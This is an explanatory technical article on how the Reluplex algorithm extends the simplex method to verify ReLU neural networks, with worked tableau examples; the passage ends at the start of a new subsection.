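# How Reluplex repairs violated ReLU constraints inside the simplex method

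## Neural network queries and the simplex method

Reluplex is an algorithm for proving facts about neural networks. Given a network and a set of linear conditions on its inputs and outputs, it either finds an input that meets all the conditions or proves that none exists. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Reluplex* and tested it on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The name combines ReLU, the function these networks apply at each hidden neuron, with simplex, a much older method for linear constraints. Reluplex keeps nearly all of the simplex method and adds a few rules for ReLUs.

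### Networks and queries

A neural network of the kind at issue here passes numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron in a hidden layer (any layer between the input and the output) takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the result. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the activation function max(0, x): it leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into 0. If the vector Vᵢ₋₁ holds the values of one layer, the next hidden layer has the values

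Vᵢ = ReLU(WᵢVᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ)

where Wᵢ is a matrix of weights, Bᵢ is a vector of biases, and the ReLU acts on each entry separately. The output layer consists of weighted sums with no ReLU after them. Training sets the weights and biases. Verification starts once training is over, so for its purposes they are constants.

For example, a very small network might have one input x, two hidden neurons with the values max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and an output y that is their sum. Then y equals |x| for every input.

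A query consists of a network and linear conditions on its inputs and outputs, such as −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and y ≥ 1.5 for the network just described. The answer is SAT if some input satisfies all the conditions and UNSAT if none does. This query is UNSAT because |x| cannot reach 1.5 on that range.

People who verify a network usually want to show that a property holds for every input in some region, and they encode its violation as the query. To prove that the output stays below 1.5 whenever x lies between −1 and 1, they ask for an input in that range whose output is 1.5 or more. UNSAT means that the property holds. SAT means that it fails, and the satisfying values include a concrete counterexample. Searching for a violation is useful because the property covers infinitely many inputs, but a single input is enough to violate it.

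The ACAS Xu networks are a realistically sized example. Each has five inputs, which describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and five outputs, which score five possible advisories. The network recommends the advisory with the lowest score. Katz and colleagues checked, for example, whether a network ever returns "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. The query combines bounds that place the intruder there with four inequalities that put the score of "clear of conflict" at or below each of the other scores. Some properties need more than one query. Checking that a network always advises a strong right turn takes a separate query for each of the other four advisories, because the property fails if any of their scores is at or below that of the strong right turn.

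### Why ReLUs make queries hard

Without ReLUs, a query is a system of linear equations and inequalities, which computers can solve in polynomial time. Each ReLU adds a choice between two phases. In the active phase, its input is at least 0 and its output equals its input. In the inactive phase, its input is at most 0 and its output is 0. Both phases are linear, so fixing the phase of every neuron makes the whole query linear. The difficulty is that a network with n hidden neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations of phases.

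The network that computes |x| has two ReLUs and so four combinations of active and inactive neurons. One covers the inputs x ≥ 0, another covers x ≤ 0, and the remaining two (both neurons active, both inactive) allow only x = 0. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and so up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. As in the small network, many of them will allow few inputs or none, but a solver still has to determine which. Katz and colleagues report that this exponential growth also occurs in practice, and that enumerating the cases works only for very small networks. Earlier dedicated tools had handled a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

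Probably no method can always avoid the blow-up, because the problem is NP-complete. This means that a computer can check a proposed certificate for a SAT answer in polynomial time, and that every other problem with this property can be translated into this one. Katz and colleagues gave a proof in the appendix to the 2017 paper. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, agreed with the conclusion but found and closed a gap in each half of the proof.

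For the first half, Katz and colleagues used the satisfying input as the certificate, which is checked by running it through the network and seeing whether the conditions hold. They did not show that some satisfying input can always be written with a reasonable number of digits, and without such a bound the check is not guaranteed to be quick. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list that gives one phase for each ReLU. Checking this list means solving one linear program (a system of linear constraints, possibly with something to maximise). The missing bound on the digits follows from a standard result about linear programs with rational coefficients.

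The other half is a reduction from 3-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to variables so that every clause in a list has at least one true literal out of three. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and a small group of neurons for each clause. A literal is either a variable x or its negation, which is computed as 1 − x. For a clause with literals q₁, q₂ and q₃, the neurons compute 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃), which is 1 if any literal is 1 and 0 if none is. The network outputs the sum of these values, and the query requires it to equal the number of clauses.

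The last step is to restrict the inputs to 0 or 1, since linear conditions alone would also allow values such as 0.4. Katz and colleagues added another group of neurons for this, but Sälzer and Lange showed that every input between 0 and 1 satisfies the condition it imposes. Sälzer and Lange's replacement computes max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1.

Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It becomes solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed bound, which again shows that the difficulty comes from the ReLU phases.

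NP-completeness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P differs from NP, which nobody has settled. Fortnow (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, lists the question among the problems that AI has not solved. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables. The new algorithm does not help with verifying networks, because Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

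### Simplex as a test of feasibility

The simplex method is best known for maximising a linear objective under linear constraints. It has two phases, which are unrelated to the phases of a ReLU. Phase one finds any point that satisfies the constraints, and phase two moves from there to the best one. A query has no objective, so it needs only phase one. *Using the simplex algorithm for SMT solving* (2017) makes the same point about a wider class of problems, where the solver can stop once it finds a feasible point.

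That wider class is satisfiability modulo theories, or SMT. An SMT solver decides whether a logical formula has a solution when its symbols have a fixed meaning, such as arithmetic on the real numbers. It pairs a SAT engine, which handles the formula's "and", "or" and "not", with a theory solver, which checks whether a plain list of constraints can all be true at once. This arrangement is usually called DPLL(T), and Katz and colleagues designed Reluplex to be a theory solver within it.

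The standard version of simplex for this setting comes from Dutertre and de Moura's 2006 paper, *A Fast Linear-Arithmetic Solver for DPLL(T)*. They noticed that existing solvers spent much of their effort adding equations as the SAT engine made choices and removing them when it backtracked. Their method keeps the equations fixed and changes only the bounds on variables, so backtracking takes very little computation. Their prototype failed on 62 of 1,343 benchmark problems, while Yices, an earlier solver from the same laboratory, failed on 229. According to *Simplex with Sum of Infeasibilities for SMT*, this algorithm became the core of linear arithmetic in nearly every leading SMT solver. The fixed equations suit Reluplex too, because its case splits also change only bounds.

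Katz and colleagues present simplex as a small set of rules that act on four pieces of data:

- The tableau is a system of linear equations, each of which expresses one variable through others.
- The variables on the left-hand sides are basic, and all the rest are non-basic. One can set a non-basic variable directly, whereas the value of a basic variable follows from its row.
- Each variable x has a lower bound l(x) and an upper bound u(x), either of which may be infinite.
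- The assignment α gives every variable its current value.

Each condition first gets a new basic variable. For example, −x + y ≤ 1 becomes the equation s₁ = −x + y with an upper bound of 1 on s₁. A condition with ≥ gives a lower bound, and an equality gives both. Because every constant is now in the bounds, setting all variables to 0 satisfies every equation, so the search starts from that assignment.

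Two operations do the work. An update adds some amount δ to a non-basic variable xⱼ and recomputes the basic variables that depend on it. With Tᵢⱼ for the coefficient of xⱼ in the row of xᵢ, the new values are

α′(xⱼ) = α(xⱼ) + δ, and α′(xᵢ) = α(xᵢ) + δ·Tᵢⱼ for every basic xᵢ.

A pivot exchanges a basic variable xᵢ for a non-basic variable xⱼ whose coefficient in that row is not 0. It solves the row xᵢ = Σ cₖxₖ for xⱼ,

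xⱼ = xᵢ/cⱼ − Σ (cₖ/cⱼ)xₖ, where the sum runs over all k other than j,

and substitutes the right-hand side for xⱼ in every other row. No value changes, and neither does the set of solutions. The only difference is that one can now set xᵢ directly. (The textbook by Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, prints this formula with the signs reversed, although its worked examples come out right.)

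A pivot is of use only if the entering variable xⱼ has room to move in the helpful direction. Suppose that xᵢ is too small. It grows if a non-basic variable with a positive coefficient increases or one with a negative coefficient decreases. The set slack⁺(xᵢ) collects the variables that can still do this:

slack⁺(xᵢ) = the non-basic xⱼ with Tᵢⱼ > 0 and α(xⱼ) < u(xⱼ), or with Tᵢⱼ < 0 and α(xⱼ) > l(xⱼ).

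For a variable that is too large, the set of candidates is

slack⁻(xᵢ) = the non-basic xⱼ with Tᵢⱼ < 0 and α(xⱼ) < u(xⱼ), or with Tᵢⱼ > 0 and α(xⱼ) > l(xⱼ).

The whole method then comes down to five rules.

| Rule | When it applies | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Pivot₁ | A basic xᵢ is below its lower bound and xⱼ is in slack⁺(xᵢ) | Pivots xᵢ with xⱼ |
| Pivot₂ | A basic xᵢ is above its upper bound and xⱼ is in slack⁻(xᵢ) | Pivots xᵢ with xⱼ |
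| Update | A non-basic xⱼ is outside its bounds | Adds a δ that brings xⱼ within them |
| Failure | A basic xᵢ is below its lower bound and slack⁺(xᵢ) is empty, or above its upper bound and slack⁻(xᵢ) is empty | Answers UNSAT |
| Success | Every variable is within its bounds | Answers SAT |

### A run with two variables

Dutertre and de Moura give an example that is small enough to follow by hand. The variables are x and y, the conditions are −8 ≤ x ≤ −4 and −x + y ≤ 1, and the tableau is

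s₁ = −x + y
s₂ = x + y

where s₁ has the upper bound 1 and s₂ has no bounds for the moment. Under the five rules the run goes as follows.

| Step | x | y | s₁ | s₂ | Out of bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | x, above −4 |
| Update x with δ = −4 | −4 | 0 | 4 | −4 | s₁, above 1 |
| Pivot₂ on s₁ and y | −4 | 0 | 4 | −4 | s₁, above 1 |
| Update s₁ with δ = −3 | −4 | −3 | 1 | −7 | none |

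At the start x is non-basic, so an update can set it to −4. This raises s₁ to 4. Since s₁ is basic, it needs a pivot before it can be updated. Raising x or lowering y would lower s₁, but x is already at its upper bound, so slack⁻(s₁) contains only y. Solving the first row for y gives y = x + s₁, and substituting this into the second gives s₂ = 2x + s₁. Now that s₁ is non-basic, an update lowers it by 3, which lowers y and s₂ by the same amount. Success then applies because x = −4 and y = −3 satisfy the conditions.

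Adding the condition x + y ≥ −3 gives s₂ a lower bound of −3. Its value is −7, so it must increase. In the row s₂ = 2x + s₁, both coefficients are positive and both variables are at their upper bounds, so slack⁺(s₂) is empty and Failure gives UNSAT. This is correct because x ≤ −4 and s₁ ≤ 1 imply 2x + s₁ ≤ −7. The same reasoning works for any row to which Failure applies, because an empty slack set means that no variable on the right-hand side can move further in the direction that would help. Dutertre and de Moura also use the row to build an explanation, consisting of the bounds x ≤ −4, s₁ ≤ 1 and s₂ ≥ −3, and pass it to the SAT engine. The explanation omits −8 ≤ x because that bound played no part in the conflict.

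### Termination, and broken bounds

The rules do not specify which out-of-bounds variable to repair next or which member of a slack set to pivot with, and a bad series of choices can make the procedure cycle forever. Bland's rule prevents this by putting all the variables in a fixed order and always choosing the first basic variable that is out of bounds, then the first suitable non-basic one. As Albarghouthi explains, a run under this rule never returns to the same set of basic variables. There are finitely many such sets, so the run must end. Dutertre and de Moura build the rule into their procedure.

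Proving that a simplex method terminates does not show that it runs quickly. In November 2026 OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, as Kalai (2026) recounts in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. The conjecture said that any two corners of a polytope are connected by a path of at most polynomially many edges. A simplex method that walks from corner to corner of the feasible region therefore cannot always finish in polynomial time. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, expects little practical effect, since real implementations differ from this corner-to-corner model in many ways and the smallest counterexample has dimension 10^(10¹⁹). Other algorithms for linear programs are guaranteed to run in polynomial time.

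For Reluplex, how simplex treats its constraints matters more than its worst-case running time. Simplex keeps the equations satisfied throughout a run. The initial all-zero assignment satisfies them, each update recomputes the variables that depend on the one it changes, and a pivot only rewrites the equations. Some bounds are violated at the start, and simplex repairs them one at a time, though repairing one may violate another. In one of Albarghouthi's examples, the constraints include x + y ≥ 0 and −2x + y ≥ 2. Moving x from 0 to −1 satisfies the second but violates the first, and a further step to x = −2/3 and y = 2/3 satisfies both.

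Dutertre and de Moura keep every non-basic variable within its bounds throughout, so only basic variables can violate theirs. The rules of Katz and colleagues also allow a non-basic variable to violate its bounds, as x did at the start of the run above, and Update corrects it. Reluplex similarly allows the two variables that represent a neuron to violate the ReLU constraint until pivots and updates repair the violation.

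## How a ReLU constraint is represented, broken and repaired

Simplex can tolerate a violated bound because each bound is a separate condition that the solver can check against the current values and restore later. A ReLU in a network is originally a step in a computation that turns one number into another, so there is no condition to violate. Katz and colleagues therefore rewrite the network first, turning each ReLU into a condition that can hold or fail at any point in a run and that relates two separate variables.

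### A theory with a ReLU predicate

In SMT, a theory is a set of symbols with a fixed meaning. Linear real arithmetic, the theory that simplex handles, has the rational numbers, the operations +, − and ·, and the comparisons ≤ and ≥. It allows a product only if one factor is a constant. These symbols can express a ReLU only with the help of an "or". The condition y = max(0, x) becomes

(x ≥ 0 and y = x) or (x ≤ 0 and y = 0).

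With this encoding every "or" falls to the SAT engine, which in the worst case tries all 2ⁿ combinations of phases.

Katz and colleagues add a predicate, ReLU(x, y), to the theory. It is true exactly when y = max(0, x). An atomic formula is then either a linear inequality or this predicate applied to two linear terms. A network and the conditions on its inputs and outputs form a single list of atomic formulas, with no "or" unless the conditions contain one. The theory solver receives the whole list at once, and nobody has to choose a phase for each ReLU beforehand.

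A predicate suits Reluplex better than a function because the solver needs to be able to violate a ReLU constraint and repair it later. ReLU(x, y) relates two variables that each already have a value, and those values may not satisfy y = max(0, x). If y were defined as max(0, x), its value would follow from x and could never be wrong.

### One neuron, two variables

Each hidden neuron becomes a ReLU pair. The backward-facing variable xᵇ represents the weighted sum the neuron receives from the previous layer, and the forward-facing variable xᶠ represents the value it passes to the next layer. Only the atom ReLU(xᵇ, xᶠ) links the two. In the lecture slides *Verification of Machine Learning Programs*, Katz (2018) writes these variables as xʷ ("weighted sum") and xᵃ ("activation") and stresses that they change independently.

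The small network that computes |x| shows the encoding. It has an input x, two hidden neurons and an output y, which gives six variables: x, x₁ᵇ, x₁ᶠ, x₂ᵇ, x₂ᶠ and y. The weighted sums become three equations, each with a new basic variable:

a₁ = −x + x₁ᵇ
a₂ = x + x₂ᵇ
a₃ = −x₁ᶠ − x₂ᶠ + y

The lower and upper bounds of a₁, a₂ and a₃ are all 0, so the three equations reduce to x₁ᵇ = x, x₂ᵇ = −x and y = x₁ᶠ + x₂ᶠ. A bias would be included in the bounds. If the first neuron received x + 3, for example, both bounds of a₁ would be 3. The forward-facing variables have a lower bound of 0 because a ReLU never returns a negative number, and the backward-facing variables start without bounds.

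This encoding gives an ACAS Xu network 600 variables for its 300 hidden neurons, 5 for its inputs and 5 for its outputs. It also gives 305 equations, one for each hidden neuron and one for each output. The query about "clear of conflict" adds four more equations to compare outputs. The tableau then has 309 rows and 610 non-basic variables, and pivots don't change either number.

### What always holds and what may fail

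Reluplex keeps all its data in a configuration, which is either one of the two answers, SAT and UNSAT, or a tuple

⟨B, T, l, u, α, R⟩.

Reluplex takes five parts of its state from simplex: the set B of basic variables, the tableau T, the lower bounds l, the upper bounds u, and the assignment α. It adds R, the set of ReLU pairs, which stays the same for the whole run.

At each step, the assignment may violate bounds or ReLU constraints, but it satisfies the tableau's equations, as in simplex, because the new repair rules also use only updates and pivots.

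Even though the equations are guaranteed to hold, a neuron's input may not equal the weighted sum that the network would compute. Suppose that x is 0 and x₁ᵇ is 0.5 in the network above. The first equation still holds, with a₁ = 0.5, but a₁ should be 0. This error appears in the configuration as a violated bound on a₁. In the middle of a run, both the weighted sums and the ReLUs may be wrong, so the assignment need not describe anything that the network could do.

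At the start, all variables are 0, so every ReLU holds (max(0, 0) = 0) and only bounds can be violated. ReLUs break later, as a side effect of repairing bounds. For instance, if the query requires a positive y, simplex may raise y and then raise x₁ᶠ to bring a₃ back to 0, while leaving x₁ᵇ unchanged. This can happen because simplex works only with equations and bounds, and no equation connects x₁ᶠ to x₁ᵇ.

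### The repair rules

Reluplex keeps four of the five simplex rules: Pivot₁, Pivot₂, Update and Failure. It drops Success, which would accept an assignment even if it broke ReLU constraints. The 2017 paper adds four rules for ReLU pairs and a fifth, ReluSplit, for case splits.

| Rule | When it applies | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Update_b | xᵇ is non-basic, α(xᶠ) ≠ max(0, α(xᵇ)), and α(xᶠ) ≥ 0 | Adds α(xᶠ) − α(xᵇ) to xᵇ, which sets it to the value of xᶠ |
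| Update_f | xᶠ is non-basic and α(xᶠ) ≠ max(0, α(xᵇ)) | Adds max(0, α(xᵇ)) − α(xᶠ) to xᶠ, which sets it to max(0, α(xᵇ)) |
| PivotForRelu | A basic xᵢ belongs to a ReLU pair, and a non-basic xⱼ has Tᵢⱼ ≠ 0 | Pivots xᵢ with xⱼ |
| ReluSuccess | Every variable is within its bounds and every pair satisfies α(xᶠ) = max(0, α(xᵇ)) | Answers SAT |

Update_b repairs a violated ReLU constraint by keeping the neuron's output and changing its input to match, while Update_f keeps the input and recomputes the output. The results can differ considerably, as these examples show, assuming that changing one member of the pair leaves the other unchanged.

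| xᵇ and xᶠ before | After Update_b | After Update_f |
|---|---|---|
| −1 and 2 | 2 and 2 | −1 and 0 |
| 3 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 3 and 3 |
| 3 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 3 and 3 |
| −1 and −2 | does not apply | −1 and 0 |

In the first row, Update_b makes the neuron active and Update_f makes it inactive. Neither rule changes a bound, so a later step can move the same pair back to the other phase.

The last row shows why Update_b requires xᶠ to be at least 0. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so no value of xᵇ can match xᶠ = −2. When xᶠ is at least 0, copying it into xᵇ always repairs the pair, because the ReLU returns nonnegative numbers unchanged. Update_f needs no such condition, because it sets xᶠ to max(0, α(xᵇ)), which is the correct output for any value of xᵇ.

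Both rules also require the variable they change to be non-basic, because assigning a new value to a basic variable would make its row false. If only one member of a broken pair is non-basic, the solver can use the rule for that member. If both are basic, neither rule applies. If all the bounds also hold, no simplex rule applies either, and the solver would be stuck at a broken ReLU unless it split.

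PivotForRelu removes this obstacle by exchanging a basic member of the pair with a non-basic variable. Like every pivot, this changes no values, so the pair is still broken, but an update can now change that member directly. A non-basic variable outside the pair is always available for the exchange. Both members of every pair start out non-basic, so the tableau allows them any two values, and pivots do not change what it allows. If a basic member's row contained no variable from outside the pair, it would force that member to be 0 or a fixed multiple of the other member, which would contradict this.

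PivotForRelu has looser premises than Pivot₁ and Pivot₂. The entering variable needs no slack, and the ReLU pair does not have to be broken. On its own, the rule would allow endless pointless pivots, so its usefulness depends on the order in which a solver applies the rules.

ReluSuccess checks that every variable is within its bounds and every ReLU constraint holds. It can skip the equations because they always hold. When it applies, every auxiliary variable such as a₁ has its required value, so every weighted sum is correct. Since the ReLU constraints also hold, the assignment describes a real evaluation of the network, and its input values are a counterexample to the property being verified.

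None of the four rules returns UNSAT; that result still comes from Failure, which depends only on equations and bounds. If a row cannot meet its bound, the linear relaxation (the query without its ReLU constraints) has no solution, so the full query has none either. A broken ReLU does not prove whether a solution exists. Since the repair rules leave all bounds unchanged, they can lead to UNSAT only when the linear relaxation is already unsatisfiable. For all other UNSAT queries, the solver has to narrow the bounds by some other means, such as a case split.

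### The order of the search

As presented, the rules can fire in any order, whenever their premises hold. Katz and colleagues used a fixed order in their implementation. They repaired every violated bound first, turned to the ReLUs only once all variables were within their bounds, and went back to the bounds if a ReLU repair had disturbed them. In pseudocode:

```
set every variable to 0

repeat
    while some variable is outside its bounds
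        if Failure applies, answer UNSAT
        otherwise apply Pivot₁, Pivot₂ or Update

    if every ReLU pair holds, answer SAT          (ReluSuccess)

    choose a broken pair (xᵇ, xᶠ)
    if this pair has reached the splitting threshold, split on it
    otherwise
        if xᵇ and xᶠ are both basic, apply PivotForRelu to one of them
        apply Update_b or Update_f
```

After a split, an UNSAT answer covers only the case in which it arises.

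The inner loop is ordinary simplex, so a rule such as Bland's guarantees that it ends. If the linear relaxation has no solution, Failure applies and the whole run ends before the solver works on any ReLUs. If the loop ends without a failure, every xᶠ is at least 0, because 0 is its lower bound. The extra premise of Update_b therefore holds whenever a solver using this search order repairs a ReLU. The premise matters only for a solver that repairs ReLUs while some bounds are still violated.

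Each time the algorithm returns to the inner loop, it starts from the current tableau and assignment, so if a repair disturbed only a few variables, a few simplex steps may be enough to correct them. In the 2017 implementation, a modified version of GLPK, an open-source linear programming solver, supplied the tableau and the basic pivot and update operations. A separate engine directed the search and repaired the ReLUs.

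The published order does not specify which broken pair to repair first or whether to use Update_b or Update_f. Katz and colleagues listed better strategies for applying the rules as future work, and later solvers address both choices.

### How a repair can do harm

A repair fixes one pair without considering the rest of the query. The simplex rule Update requires a variable's new value to be within its bounds, but Update_b and Update_f do not. For example, if xᵇ has an upper bound of 1 and xᶠ is 2, Update_b sets xᵇ to 2, which violates that bound.

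More often, the repair causes new violations in basic variables. In the initial tableau, each xᵇ occurs in one equation, the one for its own weighted sum. Each xᶠ occurs in the equation of every neuron in the next layer if the layers are fully connected. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 neurons in six hidden layers, about 50 per layer. So early in a run, Update_b can push one auxiliary variable out of bounds, while Update_f on a neuron in the middle of the network can push out around 50. Later pivots mix the rows, and this difference disappears.

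Simplex must then restore those bounds. It may move the repaired variable back, which breaks the same ReLU again, or change variables in a neighbouring layer, which can break the ReLUs there. For example, after Update_b raises xᵇ, simplex can make the weighted sum match it by raising the xᶠ of a neuron in the previous layer. That neuron may now have the wrong output for its input.

A repair can also fail to fix its own pair. This happens when one member is non-basic and the other is basic with the first in its row, so that the two move together. A query with one ReLU pair and the single condition 2xᶠ − xᵇ ≥ 2 is enough to show it. The tableau is

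s = 2xᶠ − xᵇ,

where s has a lower bound of 2 and xᶠ has a lower bound of 0. In the active phase the condition amounts to xᵇ ≥ 2, and in the inactive phase to xᵇ ≤ −2, so the query is SAT.

At the start all three variables are 0 and s is too small. Pivot₁ can exchange s with xᶠ, which gives the row

xᶠ = ½s + ½xᵇ.

Update then raises s to 2, and xᶠ becomes 1 while xᵇ stays at 0. All bounds now hold, but the ReLU constraint is violated because xᶠ should equal max(0, xᵇ), which is 0.

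These values lie exactly halfway between two solutions, one with xᵇ = −2 and xᶠ = 0, the other with xᵇ = 2 and xᶠ = 2. The midpoint between two solutions always satisfies linear constraints, but it can violate a ReLU constraint because the ReLU's graph bends at 0. Katz compares a broken ReLU to a violated bound, since both can be repaired step by step with pivots and updates. The comparison holds for these repair steps, but the values that satisfy a bound form a single interval, whereas the solutions here form two separate pieces, and simplex has stopped in the gap between them.

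The rules allow several ways forward from here, and they end very differently.

| Next steps | xᵇ | xᶠ | s | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 1 | 2 | the ReLU |
| Update_b | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | the ReLU |
| PivotForRelu on xᶠ and s, then Update_b | 1 | 1 | 1 | the bound on s |
| PivotForRelu on xᶠ and xᵇ, then Update_f | −2 | 0 | 2 | nothing |

In the second row, Update_b raises xᵇ to 1 to match xᶠ. But xᶠ depends on xᵇ with a coefficient of ½, so it rises to 1.5. Another Update_b raises xᵇ to 1.5 and xᶠ to 1.75. Each update halves the gap between them but never reduces it to zero.

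Let t be the coefficient of xᵇ in the row of xᶠ. Update_b adds δ = α(xᶠ) − α(xᵇ) to xᵇ, which adds tδ to xᶠ. The new value of xᵇ equals the old value of xᶠ, so the two variables now differ by tδ. Because δ is never 0 when the rule applies, Update_b repairs its own pair only if t is 0. If t is greater than 1 or less than −1, the update widens the gap.

The repair in the third row avoids the link. PivotForRelu exchanges xᶠ with s, which restores the original equation and makes both members of the pair non-basic. Update_b can then change xᵇ without changing xᶠ. The ReLU now holds, but s falls to 1, below its bound. If simplex next raises s by increasing xᶠ, the values become 1 and 1.5, as in the second row. However, the extra pivot guarantees that a repair fixes its own pair, and it is always available because the row of a basic member always contains a variable from outside the pair. The pivot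 is optional under the 2017 rules.

In the last row the link is useful. Pivoting xᵇ and xᶠ gives xᵇ = 2xᶠ − s, so when Update_f lowers xᶠ from 1 to 0, xᵇ drops to −2. An inactive ReLU accepts any input of 0 or less, so the constraint holds and ReluSuccess returns SAT. If xᵇ had been positive, the link would have made Update_f fail too, because in the active phase the output must change by the same amount as the input.

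The rules don't specify which of these options the solver should take. They also include no measure of overall progress, such as a count of violations that must fall with every repair. The search strategy therefore limits how many times the solver can repair any one pair.

### What laziness hopes to gain

Reluplex leaves a ReLU undecided for as long as it can and splits on it only if it is repeatedly violated, an approach Katz's slides call lazy splitting. Splitting on every ReLU at the outset would avoid these complications, since each case would be a linear problem that simplex can solve, but it would bring back the exponential number of cases.

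When a query is SAT, the solver may be able to avoid splitting into cases, because a solution needs values that satisfy every ReLU, and the phases follow from those values. In the last row of the table above, the neuron is inactive, although the solver never considered the two phases separately. In a larger network, many pairs may already satisfy their ReLU constraints once simplex has fixed the bound violations, and a pair that never breaks its constraint needs no repairs.

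To return UNSAT, the solver has to exclude every combination of phases, but a contradiction may involve only a few neurons. Suppose that fixing the phases of 10 neurons out of 300 is enough to make some row violate its bound, whatever the phases of the other 290. Then Failure excludes all 2²⁹⁰ combinations of those other phases in one step. A solver that had first chosen phases for the 290 neurons might run into the same contradiction repeatedly.

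How much this saves depends on how many ReLUs need a decision. Katz and colleagues report that in their experiments the search could ignore or discard many of them. Katz says the solver usually splits on about 20% of the ReLUs. For an ACAS Xu network that would be 60 ReLUs, with up to 2⁶⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁸. This is still enormous, but it is smaller than 2³⁰⁰ by a factor of about 10⁷².

Delaying case splits can also waste work. A case split narrows a bound that then holds throughout that case, whereas a repair changes only the current values and the form of the tableau, and the next simplex step may undo it. If most repairs fail, the solver must split anyway, after performing pivots in a tableau with hundreds of rows. The later verifier described in *Marabou 2.0* (2024) still looks for a satisfying assignment at each stage of its case analysis, but by default it uses a procedure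 called DeepSoI instead of Reluplex.

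## A complete run that needs no case split

Katz and colleagues use the small network that computes |x| as their running example to show Reluplex answering a query with only pivots and updates. The query is whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1. Any x from 0.5 to 1 works, so the answer should be SAT.

In his slides, Katz presents the same query as the violation of the property that no input between 0 and 1 produces an output between 0.5 and 1. The property is false, so the run should end with a counterexample.

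### The starting tableau

The starting tableau consists of the three equations that encode the network:

a₁ = −x + x₁ᵇ
a₂ = x + x₂ᵇ
a₃ = −x₁ᶠ − x₂ᶠ + y

At the start, the three auxiliary variables are basic and the other six are non-basic. The table of bounds lists both the names used here and the paper's names, which number the variables by layer and position.

| Variable | Name in the paper | Lower bound | Starting value | Upper bound |
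|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | v₁₁ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x₁ᵇ | v₂₁ᵇ | −∞ | 0 | ∞ |
| x₁ᶠ | v₂₁ᶠ | 0 | 0 | ∞ |
| x₂ᵇ | v₂₂ᵇ | −∞ | 0 | ∞ |
| x₂ᶠ | v₂₂ᶠ | 0 | 0 | ∞ |
| y | v₃₁ | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| a₁ | a₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₂ | a₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₃ | a₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both ReLU constraints hold, and the only violation is that y is below its lower bound of 0.5. Katz and colleagues repair bounds before ReLUs, and their run takes eight steps. The next table omits x₂ᶠ because it stays at 0 throughout.

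| Step | x | x₁ᵇ | x₁ᶠ | x₂ᵇ | y | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y too small |
| 1. Update y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₃ too large |
| 2. Pivot₂ on a₃ and x₁ᶠ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₃ too large |
| 3. Update a₃ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | first ReLU |
| 4. Update_b on x₁ᵇ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | a₁ too large |
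| 5. Pivot₂ on a₁ and x | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | a₁ too large |
| 6. Update a₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | a₂ too large |
| 7. Pivot₂ on a₂ and x₂ᵇ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | a₂ too large |
| 8. Update a₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | nothing |

### From the output back to the first neuron

Because y is non-basic and out of bounds, Update can change it directly in step 1. Increasing y by any amount from 0.5 to 1 would bring it within its bounds, and Katz and colleagues use the smallest, 0.5. Only the third row contains y, so a₃ is the only other variable that changes.

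Now a₃ is 0.5 and has to come down to 0. It is basic, so Pivot₂ first has to exchange it with a member of slack⁻(a₃). Raising x₁ᶠ or x₂ᶠ would lower a₃, and neither has an upper bound, so both belong to the set. Lowering y would also work, but y is already at its lower bound. In step 2 Katz and colleagues pivot a₃ with x₁ᶠ, which changes the third row to

x₁ᶠ = −x₂ᶠ + y − a₃.

The other two rows do not contain x₁ᶠ, so they do not change. In step 3, Update lowers a₃ to 0, which raises x₁ᶠ to 0.5 because a₃ has the coefficient −1 in the row for x₁ᶠ.

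All nine variables are now within their bounds. Plain simplex would stop here and return SAT, with an input of 0 and an output of 0.5, but the real network outputs 0 for that input. ReluSuccess does not apply, because x₁ᶠ is 0.5 while max(0, x₁ᵇ) is 0.

In this broken pair, x₁ᵇ is non-basic and x₁ᶠ is at least 0, so Update_b applies. Update_f does not apply because x₁ᶠ is basic. Step 4 raises x₁ᵇ by 0.5 to match x₁ᶠ. The row of x₁ᶠ does not contain x₁ᵇ, so x₁ᶠ does not change and the repair succeeds on the first attempt. However, the neuron's weighted sum is now 0.5 although the input is still 0, so a₁ = −x + x₁ᵇ rises to 0.5 and now violates its bound.

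### From the input to the second neuron

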